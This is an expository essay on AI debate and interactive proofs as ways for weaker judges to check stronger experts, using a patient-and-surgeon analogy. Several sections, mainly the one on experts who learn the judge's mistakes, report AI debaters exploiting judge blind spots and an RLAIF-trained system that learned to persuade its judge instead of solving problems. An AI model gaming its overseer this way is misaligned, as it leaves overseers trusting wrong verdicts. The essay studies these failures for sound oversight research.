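As early as 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* considered judges who are "imperfect in predictable ways" and warned that a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge, much as a hacker finds one in a program.

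### When more judges help

Asking more people helps a great deal if they make mistakes independently. When each of five judges is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. With 25 such judges, the majority is wrong less than once in 2,000 questions. They would have about a 96% chance of getting all 100 steps of an argument right, though this would take 2,500 judgments. In a debate, the same 25 people would only have to judge one step.

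More judges don't help if they all make the same mistake. The table compares five-person votes in three invented populations where the average person is right 80% of the time.

| How people come to be right 80% of the time | Majority right on a random question | Majority right on a question that a dishonest expert picks |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is right 80% of the time on every question | 94% | 94% |
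| People are right 95% of the time on three quarters of questions and 35% of the time on the rest | 81% | 24% |
| Everyone is always right on the same four fifths of questions and always wrong on the rest | 80% | 0% |

In the middle case, a larger jury is even worse for the honest expert. Most people get the hard questions wrong, so a majority of 101 people would answer them correctly less than 1% of the time. Goldman's problem of counting heads applies here to the novices themselves. A patient who rereads a step brings the same misconceptions to it, so her second reading is not an independent judgment either.

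Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested voting with people and AI systems as judges. Small groups of people voting on little-known scientific topics were correct 43% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. When copies of a single AI model voted, increasing the panel from three to seven raised accuracy only from 54% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. If most of the copies started with the same false belief, the vote usually preserved it.

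### Counting passed checks

Zhang and colleagues include the checker's mistakes in their model of an interactive proof with a single expert. They describe each check by the chance c that the person carries it out correctly and the chance q that a false claim passes even when she does.

Suppose the surgeon says that his treatment plan meets all ten requirements of a published guideline, and the patient can compare each one with her records. If his claim is false, the plan breaks at least one requirement, and a requirement drawn at random has at least a one in ten chance of being that one. So q is 0.9. If she is willing to accept a false claim 5% of the time, she proceeds as follows:

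1. She starts with an evidence value of 1.
2. She draws a requirement at random, asks the surgeon for the relevant record, and checks it.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)).
5. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it.

The formula in step 4 assumes the worst case, in which her mistakes always let a false claim pass. A false claim is sure to fail only if she draws a broken requirement and checks it correctly. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If c is 0.99, this bound is 90.1%, and each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.11.

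A dishonest surgeon is then like a gambler who starts with one dollar and can at best play fair games. In each round, he has at most a 90.1% chance of gaining about 11%, and otherwise he loses everything, so his money does not grow on average. His chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, no matter how he answers or when the patient stops.

An honest surgeon has to get through every round. If he always supplies the right record, the claim is certain to succeed when she makes no mistake in any of the n rounds, so his guaranteed chance is cⁿ. With ten requirements, the formulas of Zhang and colleagues give these figures:

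| Chance of a correct check (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance that she accepts a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 29 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 31 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 3% |

These calculations assume that she always draws from the complete list, that the plan and records don't change, and that c is the same in every round. The last column is a lower bound because it counts every mistake as a rejection, though a patient who misreads a record will sometimes approve a sound plan anyway. Even a bound of 75% requires her to make at most one mistake in a hundred checks.

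The honest surgeon does badly because each check is weak, so the patient needs many, and one failed check ends the review. The paper's own example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, she needs 332 passes. If she uses only a fifth of her questions for random checks and the rest to follow up on anything suspicious, she needs 1,663.

Stronger checks help much more than longer reviews. If each check exposed a false claim half the time, a patient with c = 0.99 would need only five passes and would accept a true claim at least 95% of the time.

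With only ten requirements, she can also check each one once. At c = 0.99, she would miss a broken requirement at most 1% of the time and approve a sound plan at least 90% of the time, both better than with random draws. At c = 0.9, she might miss a broken requirement 10% of the time, and she would be guaranteed only a 35% chance of approving a sound plan. Independent readers could raise c. If five people who are each right 90% of the time vote on every check, c rises to about 0.99. With random draws, she then needs 29 passes instead of 32, and her guaranteed chance of approving a sound plan rises from 3% to 78%.

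Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. Their example is checking whether two 20-by-20 tables of numbers (matrices) multiply to give a third. A person can do the full multiplication with a calculating tool, or run a quicker random test five times, where each run exposes a wrong product at least half the time. They assume that she does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so she might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. Five quick tests keep the risk at 3.3%. But when they assume that the full multiplication is half as demanding, it meets the limit too. The better choice therefore depends on how well people do each task, which nobody has measured for the tasks Zhang and colleagues discuss.

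Zhang and colleagues simulated reviews in which one AI system questioned another, but the questioner chose its own challenges and the values of q and c were unknown. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 15% of a stronger model's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On a much harder exam, it approved 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small model may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and may have challenged only the parts it partly understood. A patient who asks only about what she can follow would have the same problem.

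In a 2020 test, William Saunders and colleagues gave each human judge only one step of an argument and combined the verdicts. According to Zhang and colleagues, this exposed some invalid arguments, but people's judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step can be hard to check in isolation, because a reader who sees only "so the pressure must be higher in the second pipe" may need the earlier steps to understand it.

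The condition on c must hold for every requirement the patient might draw and every answer the surgeon might give, including an accurate answer that he deliberately words confusingly. A patient who is right 99% of the time on average doesn't meet it if she always misjudges one requirement, because a plan that breaks only that requirement will pass every check she makes. The model therefore allows for occasional mistakes, but not for consistently misjudging a particular requirement.

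### Experts who learn the judge's mistakes

Researchers call exploiting such blind spots "judge hacking". In a 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata called for solutions to it. According to Carro and colleagues, the three show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that what matters is the worst claim a debater could steer a debate towards, rather than the judge's average accuracy.

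A debater can exploit a judge's mistakes without understanding the judge's psychology. An AI system that argues in front of the same judge thousands of times will learn to repeat whatever wins, including misleading arguments. Similarly, a surgeon who has talked to hundreds of patients may have learned that a certain comparison always persuades them, without ever asking whether it is accurate.

Experiments with AI judges provide evidence of this. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one AI system's verdicts train another. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single system trained this way on mathematics problems learned to exploit the judge, because persuading the judge was often easier than solving the problem. Training with two opposed debaters reduced this exploitation. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a fixed judge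 who relied on one adviser became less accurate as the adviser became more capable, while accuracy with two debaters stayed flat.

A rival debater helps, but the judge may still have false intuitions that a dishonest debater can exploit. In an experiment with people, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the dishonest debater appealed to one of the judge's false intuitions in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

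Voudouris, Witte and Akata think that juries of different kinds of people might reduce the risk. Suppose each of five jurors is always wrong on a fifth of all questions, and each juror's fifth is chosen independently. A majority is then wrong on about 6% of questions, compared with 20% if all five share a blind spot. A debater who knows the jurors well can still steer towards that 6%. With 25 such jurors, a majority would be wrong on fewer than one question in 2,000, and the debater might not be able to work one of those into a plausible argument. These estimates assume that the jurors' errors are independent, which is hard to achieve where everyone learned the same wrong thing at school.

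Human error is a problem beyond debate. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five weaknesses that limit how well people can supervise AI systems, including biased and context-sensitive judgment, limited attention, and difficulty verifying claims without expertise. A patient seeing a doctor also has these three weaknesses.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

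A debate could still work if the judge had only a few blind spots. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a rule for this situation. He assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. For mistakes that people do know about, such as the one about the nerve test, he hopes other remedies exist.

Alice argues for a claim and Bob attacks it. Before the debate reaches any particular question, Bob marks at most a fraction ε of all questions, and on the marked questions he may replace the judge's answer with his own.

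Bob's right to change some of the judge's answers protects him when he is honest, because if the judge is wrong on at most an ε fraction of the questions, Bob can mark and correct exactly those. A dishonest Bob can also use this right to corrupt good answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins if and only if she has an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make.

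Suppose the surgeon claims that more than half of 1,000 old scans show a certain condition. A radiologist is the judge, and the second doctor may overrule her on up to 50 scans, so ε is 5%. The outcome depends on how many scans really show the condition.

| Scans that show the condition | Radiologist's count | Lowest count the second doctor can reach | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 520, because she takes a harmless shadow for the condition on 40 scans | 470 | The second doctor, rightly |
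| 600 | 600 | 550 | The surgeon, rightly |
| 600 | 550, because she misses 50 | 500 | The second doctor, wrongly |
| 530 | 530 | 480 | The second doctor, wrongly |

In the first case, the second doctor needs only to correct the 40 misread scans, which he can do without lying. The last two cases show that a true claim now needs enough support to survive the radiologist's mistakes and the second doctor's changes combined. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold never has this much support, because Bob needs to overrule only one of them. Chen and colleagues' robustness condition and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stability condition also exclude such chains, so none of these proposals helps a surgeon whose case for operating is a chain.

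Bob also has to decide in advance which answers he will overrule. If he could wait until the debate had come down to a single scan, he would overrule that answer, and the limit of 50 would not constrain him. But the full set of marked questions can be far too large to write down. Irving's solution, as in cross-examination, is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, someone asks Cliff whether he would overrule the judge on it, then resets him. Someone also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he does not overrule too often.

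The drawback is that Cliff must have thought about everything beforehand. Irving considers building Cliff up during the debate, but does not know how to do it when different parts of an argument depend on the same questions. He is also unsure what the rule still guarantees if the debaters have limited computing power.

A doctor could instead list the kinds of questions he thinks patients get wrong, such as "anything about what a positive test means". Someone else could then check that these make up no more than one in twenty of the questions patients have to answer.

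### One in twenty of which questions?

The rule limits Bob to a fraction of questions, and the size of that fraction depends on how often each question comes up. Irving describes two ways to count, using either the questions people normally face or the questions that come up at the end of debates between skilled debaters.

A judge's error rate can be far higher in debates than in ordinary life. Suppose people misjudge only 1% of the claims they meet in ordinary life, and most of the claims they misjudge are about probabilities. A dishonest debater may be able to make every debate end on one of these probability claims. The judge would then be wrong in almost every debate, despite being right about 99% of ordinary claims.

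Counting the questions that debates produce at least measures the right thing, and Irving notes that people can always observe those questions by watching the debaters. But the assumption that judges get few of them wrong is then much less plausible, since a dishonest debater will have chosen questions that judges get wrong. If ε has to be large for the assumption to hold, hardly any argument survives Bob's changes.

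In the discussion of the proposal, one commenter asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the important questions have no known right answer. The reply is that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, which then serve as a standard. This takes a lot of checking, because even if such a team rechecked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistake, the true error rate could still be almost 1%. The method also assumes that the experts don't share the laypeople's blind spots, and that someone knows which questions to sample.

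The reply also suggests that researchers set ε by raising it until debates no longer settle the questions they need to settle, then lowering it slightly. The writer admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the strictest rule that still lets debates settle those questions, but that rule may be too lax for the mistakes judges really make.

The same commenter raises a further objection with an idealised example, in which the human judge is replaced by a device that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, something no real computer can do. Alice claims that a particular program stops. Bob may overrule the device on only a limited share of all programs, but the programs relevant to Alice's are such a tiny fraction of the total that he can overrule it on every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the device, even though the device is never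 wrong.

This works only if Bob chooses his set after hearing Alice's question. The commenter asks whether he does, and in the version with Cliff, the question comes first.

The patient's case has the same structure. Questions about her nerve are a tiny fraction of all the questions a layperson might answer, so the second doctor could overrule her on every one of them and stay far below the 5% limit. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply only to questions about her own case, and the two doctors choose those questions.

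## Random checks and unpredictable questions outside mathematics

When two experts debate, they decide which small question the judge has to answer. A verifier with only one expert has no rival expert to point out errors, so she picks her questions at random. Tax inspectors do something similar when they choose returns by lot, as do detectives when they ask a suspect something he has not rehearsed. How much of the mathematical guarantee carries over to these cases depends on what the randomness contributes.

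### What the coin tosses do

If a patient asks every surgeon the same questions in the same order and chooses any follow-up by a fixed rule, a surgeon who knows the rule can work out the whole conversation beforehand and give it to her in writing. She can check that the questions are the ones she would have asked and judge the answers as usual, so she learns nothing more by talking to him. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016) explain in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* that, for this reason, a verifier who uses no randomness can check only claims in NP, the ones with short written proofs.

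A few coin tosses do not help either. With ten tosses, the questioning can go only 1,024 ways, and the surgeon can write out his answers to all of them. Likewise, if an examiner draws questions from a published list of 1,024, candidates can learn every answer. But each further toss doubles the number of possibilities, so with 100 tosses nobody could prepare for them all.

The wine test and the graph test both depend on hiding the coin. Yet public tosses can always do the same work, which Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) prove in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* by a method based on counting. Take two graphs with 20 points each, neither of which has any symmetry, and a prover who claims that they are not isomorphic:

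1. Each graph has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabelled copies. If the graphs are isomorphic, they share the same copies. If not, there are twice as many copies in total.
2. The verifier openly draws a random rule that sorts all possible graphs into 10¹⁹ boxes, and then draws one box.
3. The prover has to produce a copy of either graph that belongs in this box, and show how he relabelled it.

The prover can succeed at least 36% of the time if the graphs are not isomorphic, but less than 25% of the time if they are, because he cannot produce copies that do not exist. The verifier plays 300 rounds, accepts if the prover succeeds in more than 30% of them, and reaches the wrong verdict about 1% of the time.

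For longer proofs, the conversion adds at most two rounds, but it lets a dishonest prover gain a little in each round by exaggerating how many outcomes of the coin tosses would favour him. In Goldwasser and Sipser's version, this gain can grow with the number of tosses. Goldreich and Leshkowitz limit it to a constant factor per round and show that their method cannot remove it entirely.

The most important condition is that the expert cannot know the question before he commits himself. A patient can let her surgeon watch her draw the numbers of the records she will check, as long as he has already handed over the records. A public draw also lets other people confirm that the patient did not choose convenient records. Her sister can confirm this later if, for example, the surgeon deposits a copy on Monday and Wednesday's lottery numbers decide which records to check. The host with the wine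 still needs her secret, because a public version would require the guest to show her something she could verify without tasting.

In a debate, randomness helps the judge very little, because the rival does the searching. For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that coin tosses can lower the minimum she must read from 20 bits to 17 at best, even if she only has to be right two times out of three. In their proof, each bit has a pair of questions that differ only in that bit but have opposite answers, and the same debate could take place about either question. A judge who doesn't read the bit gives both questions the same verdict, so she is wrong about one of them. If she reads fewer than 17 bits, she misses the differing bit in at least seven eighths of the pairs, so she is wrong at least 7 times in 16, which is more than the one in three allowed.

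This assumes that the rival can find the mistake. When he cannot, as with obfuscated arguments, the judge may have nothing better than random checks.

### How many spot checks are enough

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a reader can judge each one correctly. The table shows how many steps she has to check at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

| Mistaken steps out of 1,000 | Checks, if she never repeats a step | Checks, if each draw is independent |
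|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 258 | 299 |
| 50 | 57 | 59 |

If 5% of the steps in an expert's argument are mistaken, a novice who checks 59 steps at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, even if the argument has a million steps. If only one step is mistaken, she has to read nearly all of them to have the same chance. Random checks are therefore good for finding sloppy work but likely to miss one ruinous clause in a contract.

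Spot checks are of little use if the expert chooses them. Three satisfied customers offered as references by a builder don't show how many others were unhappy. If a fifth of his customers were unhappy, ten customers drawn at random from his complete list would include at least one of them 89% of the time. Random sampling improves on the track records that Goldman recommends, and a novice who cannot judge building work can still do it by asking customers whether their roofs leak.

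Randomness helps even when there is time for only one check. Suppose a surgeon says that he has done this operation 200 times and that none of his last 50 patients needed a second one. He is lying about one of these claims, and the patient can verify only one. If he chooses which claim she checks, he always gets away with it. The same is true if he knows she always checks his experience, because he can lie about his results instead. If she tosses a coin to choose which claim to check after he has made both, she catches him half the time.

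No rule that always accepts an honest surgeon does better against every such liar. A surgeon who lies about his experience and one who lies about his results can both say exactly what an honest surgeon would say. Each gets through whenever she checks his true claim. Since she checks only one of the two claims, their chances of getting through add up to at least 100%, so one of them gets through at least half the time.

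Random checks can also deter an expert from cheating. Suppose a garage gains £100 each time it gets away with charging for a part it did not fit, and loses £1,000 each time an inspector catches it. If the inspector checks one bill in ten at random, the garage loses £10 on average for every false bill. If the garage knows which bills the inspector will check, it can safely overcharge on the others. One customer can rarely impose such a penalty, so random checks work better for insurers, courts and hospitals, which deal with the same experts repeatedly.

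### Proofs in which one error shows up everywhere

A reader who checks a few random steps of a 1,000-step proof will probably miss a lone mistake. In 1992, theorists proved the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which shows that an expert can rewrite a proof to avoid this problem. Every true claim in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a reader can check by looking at a fixed number of random bits, however long the proof is. The right proof of a true claim always passes, and anything the expert writes for a false claim fails at least half the time.

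A simpler construction shows how this is possible. Suppose an expert claims to have set 30 switches so that they meet 1,000 conditions, each of which says whether an odd or an even number of switches in some group are on. If he lists his settings and one condition fails, a random check of one condition finds the failure once in a thousand times. The reader therefore asks him for a table that says, for every possible group of switches, whether the number that are on is odd or even. This table has about a billion entries, but she looks up very few of them:

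1. She tosses a coin for each condition and combines all those that come up heads. For example, "an odd number of 3, 8 and 20 are on" and "an even number of 8, 11 and 15 are on" combine into "an odd number of 3, 11, 15 and 20 are on". Switch 8 drops out because it counts twice.
2. She looks up the combined group in the table and sees whether the entry agrees.

The entry always agrees if every condition holds, but it disagrees half the time if even one fails, because the coin toss for that condition decides whether the combined condition comes out right. Checking one entry in the table is as likely to catch a failure as 500 spot checks.

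The expert might write a table that does not describe any real setting of the switches. To test this, the reader picks two random groups and checks that their entries fit the entry for the two groups combined. If at least a tenth of the entries would have to change for the table to be genuine, the table fails this test at least a tenth of the time. She also reads each entry she needs indirectly, by combining two random entries, so the expert cannot cheat by falsifying only the ones she needs.

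The table doubles in length with every extra switch, and these particular conditions are easy enough to solve without an expert. The full theorem covers all of NP and keeps the proof to a manageable length, which is much harder.

The theorem applies only to formal claims, but some ordinary arguments are also redundant in this way. When Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, in 1952, he assigned a sound to each of dozens of signs. A wrong sound would have spoiled every word that contained the sign. Even laypeople could then check his work against a newly found tablet. Read with his sound values, the signs next to drawings of three-legged pots spelled the Greek word for tripod, and those next to a drawing of a four-handled jar spelled a word for "four-handled".

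Redundancy protects less well against deliberate deception than against mistakes. Double-entry bookkeeping records every payment twice, so a slip usually makes the totals disagree, but a dishonest bookkeeper can enter the same false sum on both sides. The PCP theorem is remarkable because its guarantee holds even when the proof's writer wants to deceive.

Many of a surgeon's claims have few consequences that a patient could check. For example, perhaps nothing else in her records depends on his claim that pressure on the nerve causes her pain. But if he says she has had the condition for years, there should be signs of it in old prescriptions, sick notes and earlier scans. A novice who can choose which claims to examine should prefer those with consequences she can check.

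### Questioning experts apart

A verifier can also learn more by questioning two experts who cannot hear each other, even if both want to deceive her. Suppose Carla and David claim that three colours are enough to colour the points of a graph with 100 lines so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

1. The verifier picks a line at random and asks Carla for the colours of its two ends.
2. She picks one of these ends by tossing a coin, and asks David for its colour.
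3. She rejects the claim if Carla's two colours are the same, or if David's colour differs from hers.

If the verifier questioned Carla alone, Carla could invent two different colours for every line. But David does not know which line the verifier has picked, so he in effect gives each point one fixed colour. If the claim is false, at least one line must join two points to which he gives the same colour. If the verifier picks that line, Carla must break the rule or contradict David about at least one end. The verifier therefore catches them at least once in 200 rounds on average, and about 600 rounds give her a 95% chance of catching them.

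This would almost never catch a lie about a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ lines if only one line revealed it. But in 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two isolated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, including claims about graphs of this size. The result is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for "multi-prover interactive proofs". The provers must first use polynomials, as in sum-check, to put their claim into a redundant form, so that a lie produces contradictions in many places. The PCP theorem grew out of this work.

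Police officers separate suspects for much the same reason. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying. The interviewer began with questions liars would expect, then asked unexpected ones about the layout of the room and the timing of the meal, and had each person draw the restaurant. As the researchers had predicted, lying pairs gave less consistent answers than truthful pairs only on the unexpected questions. By comparing these answers, the researchers could classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly, and the drawings were especially useful.

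Expected questions work less well because liars rehearse. In *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) report that truth-tellers rarely prepare for an interview, since they trust their memories to agree. Liars agree on a simple story and leave out details that could contradict one another, so their accounts are often as consistent as truth-tellers' accounts. The review found only 20 studies of what groups of liars say, so the evidence is thin.

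### Surprise questions for one person

Someone who questions a single person has no second account to compare with the first. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether surprise questions help in this case. Sixty students fetched boxes from a remote campus building. Another sixty read the same instructions, had five minutes to prepare, and pretended to have fetched them. Ten doctoral students, who did not know who was lying, conducted the interviews from a script. The last five questions were either predictable ones about how the person had planned the task or surprise ones about places and times, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door.

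| Last five questions | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| About planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| About places and times | 75% | 55% | 65% |

None of the overall figures differed reliably from the 50% that guessing would give, though the last nearly did. Surprise questions are meant to be harder for liars, who have to invent an answer, than for people who can remember one. Liars found the interviews harder than truth-tellers did whichever questions they were asked, and surprise questions made the interviews harder for both groups by about the same amount. But people who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the interviewer had asked surprise questions.

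Surprise questions do not always help people detect lies. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, participants planned to install either a virus or harmless software on a computer. An interviewer stopped them on the way and asked expected and surprise questions, but liars' and truth-tellers' answers did not differ in plausibility or detail. Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) found in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket* that adults who watched children answer surprise questions were no better at spotting lies than adults who watched them answer expected ones.

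Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute over a meta-analysis by Vrij's group, which found that methods including surprise questions sorted liars from truth-tellers correctly 71% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Critics led by Levine pointed out that the 71% figure mixed people's judgments with statistical sorting of coded transcripts. When they separated the two, statistical sorting was right 78% of the time and people 62%. According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, the critics also found that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

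For a novice who has to decide on the spot, the 62% matters more than the 78%. The best questions in Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment led interviewers to believe 75% of truth-tellers and 45% of liars. Being believed therefore multiplies the odds that someone is honest by 5/3, whereas each right answer in the graph test doubles the odds. A second interview would add much less than the first, because a liar who was believed once would probably be believed again.

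Another limitation of surprise questions is that they can expose only people who are lying. A surgeon who has sincerely misread a scan will describe it in detail and give the same account every time. The questions in an interactive proof test the claim itself, so a sincere mistake leads to wrong answers too.

### Rehearsal, records and memory

The graph test still works when everyone knows its rules, because the verifier draws each question from more possibilities than anyone could prepare for. Interview techniques, however, depend on the suspect not knowing them. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, which covers people who fake illness, warns that liars who hear about surprise questions may add obscure details to their stories. Vernham and colleagues mention a terrorist training manual, which police found in Manchester in 2000, with instructions for group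 members to practise answers to likely questions. Likewise, a surgeon who sees hundreds of patients will soon have a good answer to any clever question that patients find on the internet.

A more promising approach is to ask for things that follow from what the person has already said. In one experiment in the malingering review, people who had memorised a false identity had to answer questions such as what their star sign was. The questioner can derive the answer from the date of birth in advance, but a liar has to work it out. Such questions, combined with a record of how people moved the mouse while answering, identified 95% of people correctly. The review adds that an honest person with no interest in astrology might also hesitate.

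Checking an answer also requires a record that the expert cannot alter. The conference organiser imagined by Zhang and colleagues has fixed records and a complete list to draw from, but a patient rarely does. If the surgeon keeps the only list of his past operations, he can leave out the bad ones, and choosing at random from the rest will not reveal them. A hospital or a public register would have to keep the list.

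An honest expert may also fail a check because he has forgotten something. The malingering review makes this point about truth-tellers, who may never have noticed a minor detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. The prover in the graph test never fails if his claim is true, so the verifier can reject him after one wrong answer. A patient who used the same rule would reject most honest doctors.

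Suppose a patient asks a surgeon 20 questions about his past cases and rejects him if he gets six or more wrong. If an honest surgeon gets 10% of such questions wrong and a dishonest one gets 50% wrong, she rejects the honest surgeon about 1% of the time and accepts the dishonest one about 2% of the time. With 20 questions, the graph test is far less likely to accept a false claim, and it never rejects a true one. The patient's error rates also assume that the surgeon's mistakes are independent, but an honest surgeon who has forgotten a whole year of cases will get every question about that year wrong.

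The novice could let the expert look up answers in his notes, since she is testing his claims rather than his memory. This is safe only if he wrote the notes before he knew what she would ask.

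## Claims without a definite truth value

Every procedure so far, from the graph test to the patient's questions about past operations, tests a claim that is either true or false. Many claims people ask experts about are less definite. Whether a patient "needs" an operation may depend on how much pain she is willing to live with, and no measurement marks the exact point at which a weak leg becomes "severely" weak.

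Shamir's theorem and the debate theorem both concern formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, so every string either belongs to the set or does not. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption about ordinary sentences. Their model starts with a function that assigns "true" or "false" to every statement a reviewer may consider. Nobody can look up these values during the review, and the model leaves out statements that have none.

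Completeness and soundness cover only true claims and false ones. If a claim is neither, the verifier could accept it always, never or half the time without violating either condition.

A debate about a claim with no definite truth value would still produce a winner, because one of the debaters always has a winning strategy. Suppose two art critics debate whether blue is sadder than grey before a judge who follows a fixed rule. With best play, the same side wins every time, even if the question has no answer, so the judge cannot tell from the verdict whether it has one.

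### Leaving out the hard cases

Complexity theorists use promise problems to formally set difficult cases aside. A promise problem has two non-overlapping sets of inputs, one for which the answer must be yes and one for which it must be no. A procedure may do anything with the remaining inputs, as if someone had promised never to supply them. The idea comes from research on code-breaking, where *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, by Even, Selman and Yacobi, described it as a "partial decision problem". Goldreich's *On Promise Problems* (2005) explains that theorists have since used it to describe many approximation tasks, which they call gap problems.

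For example, a patient wants to know whether most scans in a large archive show a certain condition. Someone promises her that either at least 60% of them do or at most 40% do. If she has a radiologist read 101 scans drawn at random and goes with the majority, she will be right about 98% of the time. The promise excludes the case where exactly half of the scans show the condition, in which her verdict would be no better than a coin toss.

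Doctors could treat some vague claims the same way. They might call a leg severely weak if it lifts less than a third of what the other leg lifts, call it not severely weak if it lifts more than two thirds, and leave the patients in between unclassified. But a procedure that is allowed to give any answer for these patients could firmly tell one of them that her weakness is severe. She needs to know whether she is a borderline case before she can rely on the verdict. This is easy to find out when the test is lifting a weight, but often it is as hard as the original question. The doctors have also replaced one sharp line with two, even though a leg that lifts 34% is hardly different from one that lifts 32%.

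### What novices ask experts

The patient's conversations with her doctors could include all of the following claims.

| Kind of claim | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "The weakness in your leg is severe." | A sharp boundary |
| Forecast | "There is a 70% chance that the nerve won't recover." | A single outcome that could show whether 70% was right |
| Value-laden | "You need the operation." | An agreed way to weigh pain against risk |
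| Moral or aesthetic | "It would be wrong to operate on someone so frightened." | A test that people with different outlooks accept |
| Disputed among experts | "Early surgery gives better results." | Qualified people who give the same answer |

The last claim may well have a definite truth value, but specialists disagree about it, so the verifier has nobody to consult. Researchers who work on debate have proposed several ways to handle such claims.

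### Ideal judgment as the standard

One could define the right answer as whatever the judge would conclude after hearing the best arguments on both sides, which requires no independent truth. Irving and colleagues concede that they have no prior definition of honesty, and they rely on the debaters to point out flaws in each other's arguments.

Taken literally, this makes debate correct by definition. If the right answer is the one that wins under optimal play, then optimal play gives the right answer with any judge, even one who always sides with the last speaker. The debate theorem avoids this circularity because the answers to a problem in PSPACE do not depend on the judge, and the theorem shows that some judge's verdicts will match them. If the patient is judging whether she should have the operation, there may be no right answer independent of her verdict.

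The definition is more informative if "the best arguments" means something other than the debate, such as everything the patient would hear if she had years to consider every argument and reply. A debate follows only one path through these arguments, so it could lead her to a different conclusion. Nobody can run the longer process, but some signs would suggest that its conclusion would differ from the debate's. One is that she changes her mind after every statement, including the last. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion during the debate to see whether it settles. Another sign is that the verdict changes when the debaters swap places.

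A settled opinion can still be a prejudice. Irving and colleagues ask whether arguments can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. The worry is reasonable, but it assumes that a judge's considered opinion can be wrong, which the definition rules out. The definition is most plausible for the patient's own preferences. If she has heard everything relevant and still thinks less pain is not worth three months off work, it is hard to see who could correct her.

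### Asking which answer is better

Barnes and Christiano found it too hard to say what makes a claim true. Their example is "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so some philosophers call the sentence false and others call it neither true nor false. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters argue about which of two answers to a question was better. A debater asked whether the King of France is bald could then answer "France has no king", which is better than "yes" or "no". Similarly, telling the patient "your left leg lifts half as much as your right" is more useful than telling her whether her weakness is severe.

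Sometimes the question is unclear. In the physics debates, a "question-definer" decided what a puzzle's wording meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge, could read other puzzles from the same set, and saw neither the debate nor the answer. The patient can do this job herself, for example by deciding whether "recover" means walking or running if her doctors ask.

Comparing answers works only if the judge's comparisons are consistent. Irving and colleagues say that a two-statement debate finds the best holiday destination if the judge can rank pairs of destinations. But a patient who compares three treatments on three criteria, and prefers whichever is better on two of them, could prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

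| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of relief | Surgery | Injections | Exercise |
| Return to work | Injections | Exercise | Surgery |
| How long the benefit lasts | Exercise | Surgery | Injections |

A patient prefers surgery to injections, injections to exercise, and exercise to surgery. Whatever the first doctor recommends, the second can name a treatment she likes better, so the second always wins. She would notice the problem if the doctors spoke in the opposite order, because the other doctor would then win.

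Irving and colleagues also want judges to accept "this can't be settled" as an answer if a debater can defend it. Without that condition, pleading ignorance would win every debate. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that she cannot offset with an advantage of Alaska. Similarly, a doctor might say that nobody knows whether the nerve will recover, and the surgeon could refute this with evidence that settles the matter. It is hard to get the balance right, because people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time but might not notice when a debater should have done so and did not.

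### Scoring probabilities

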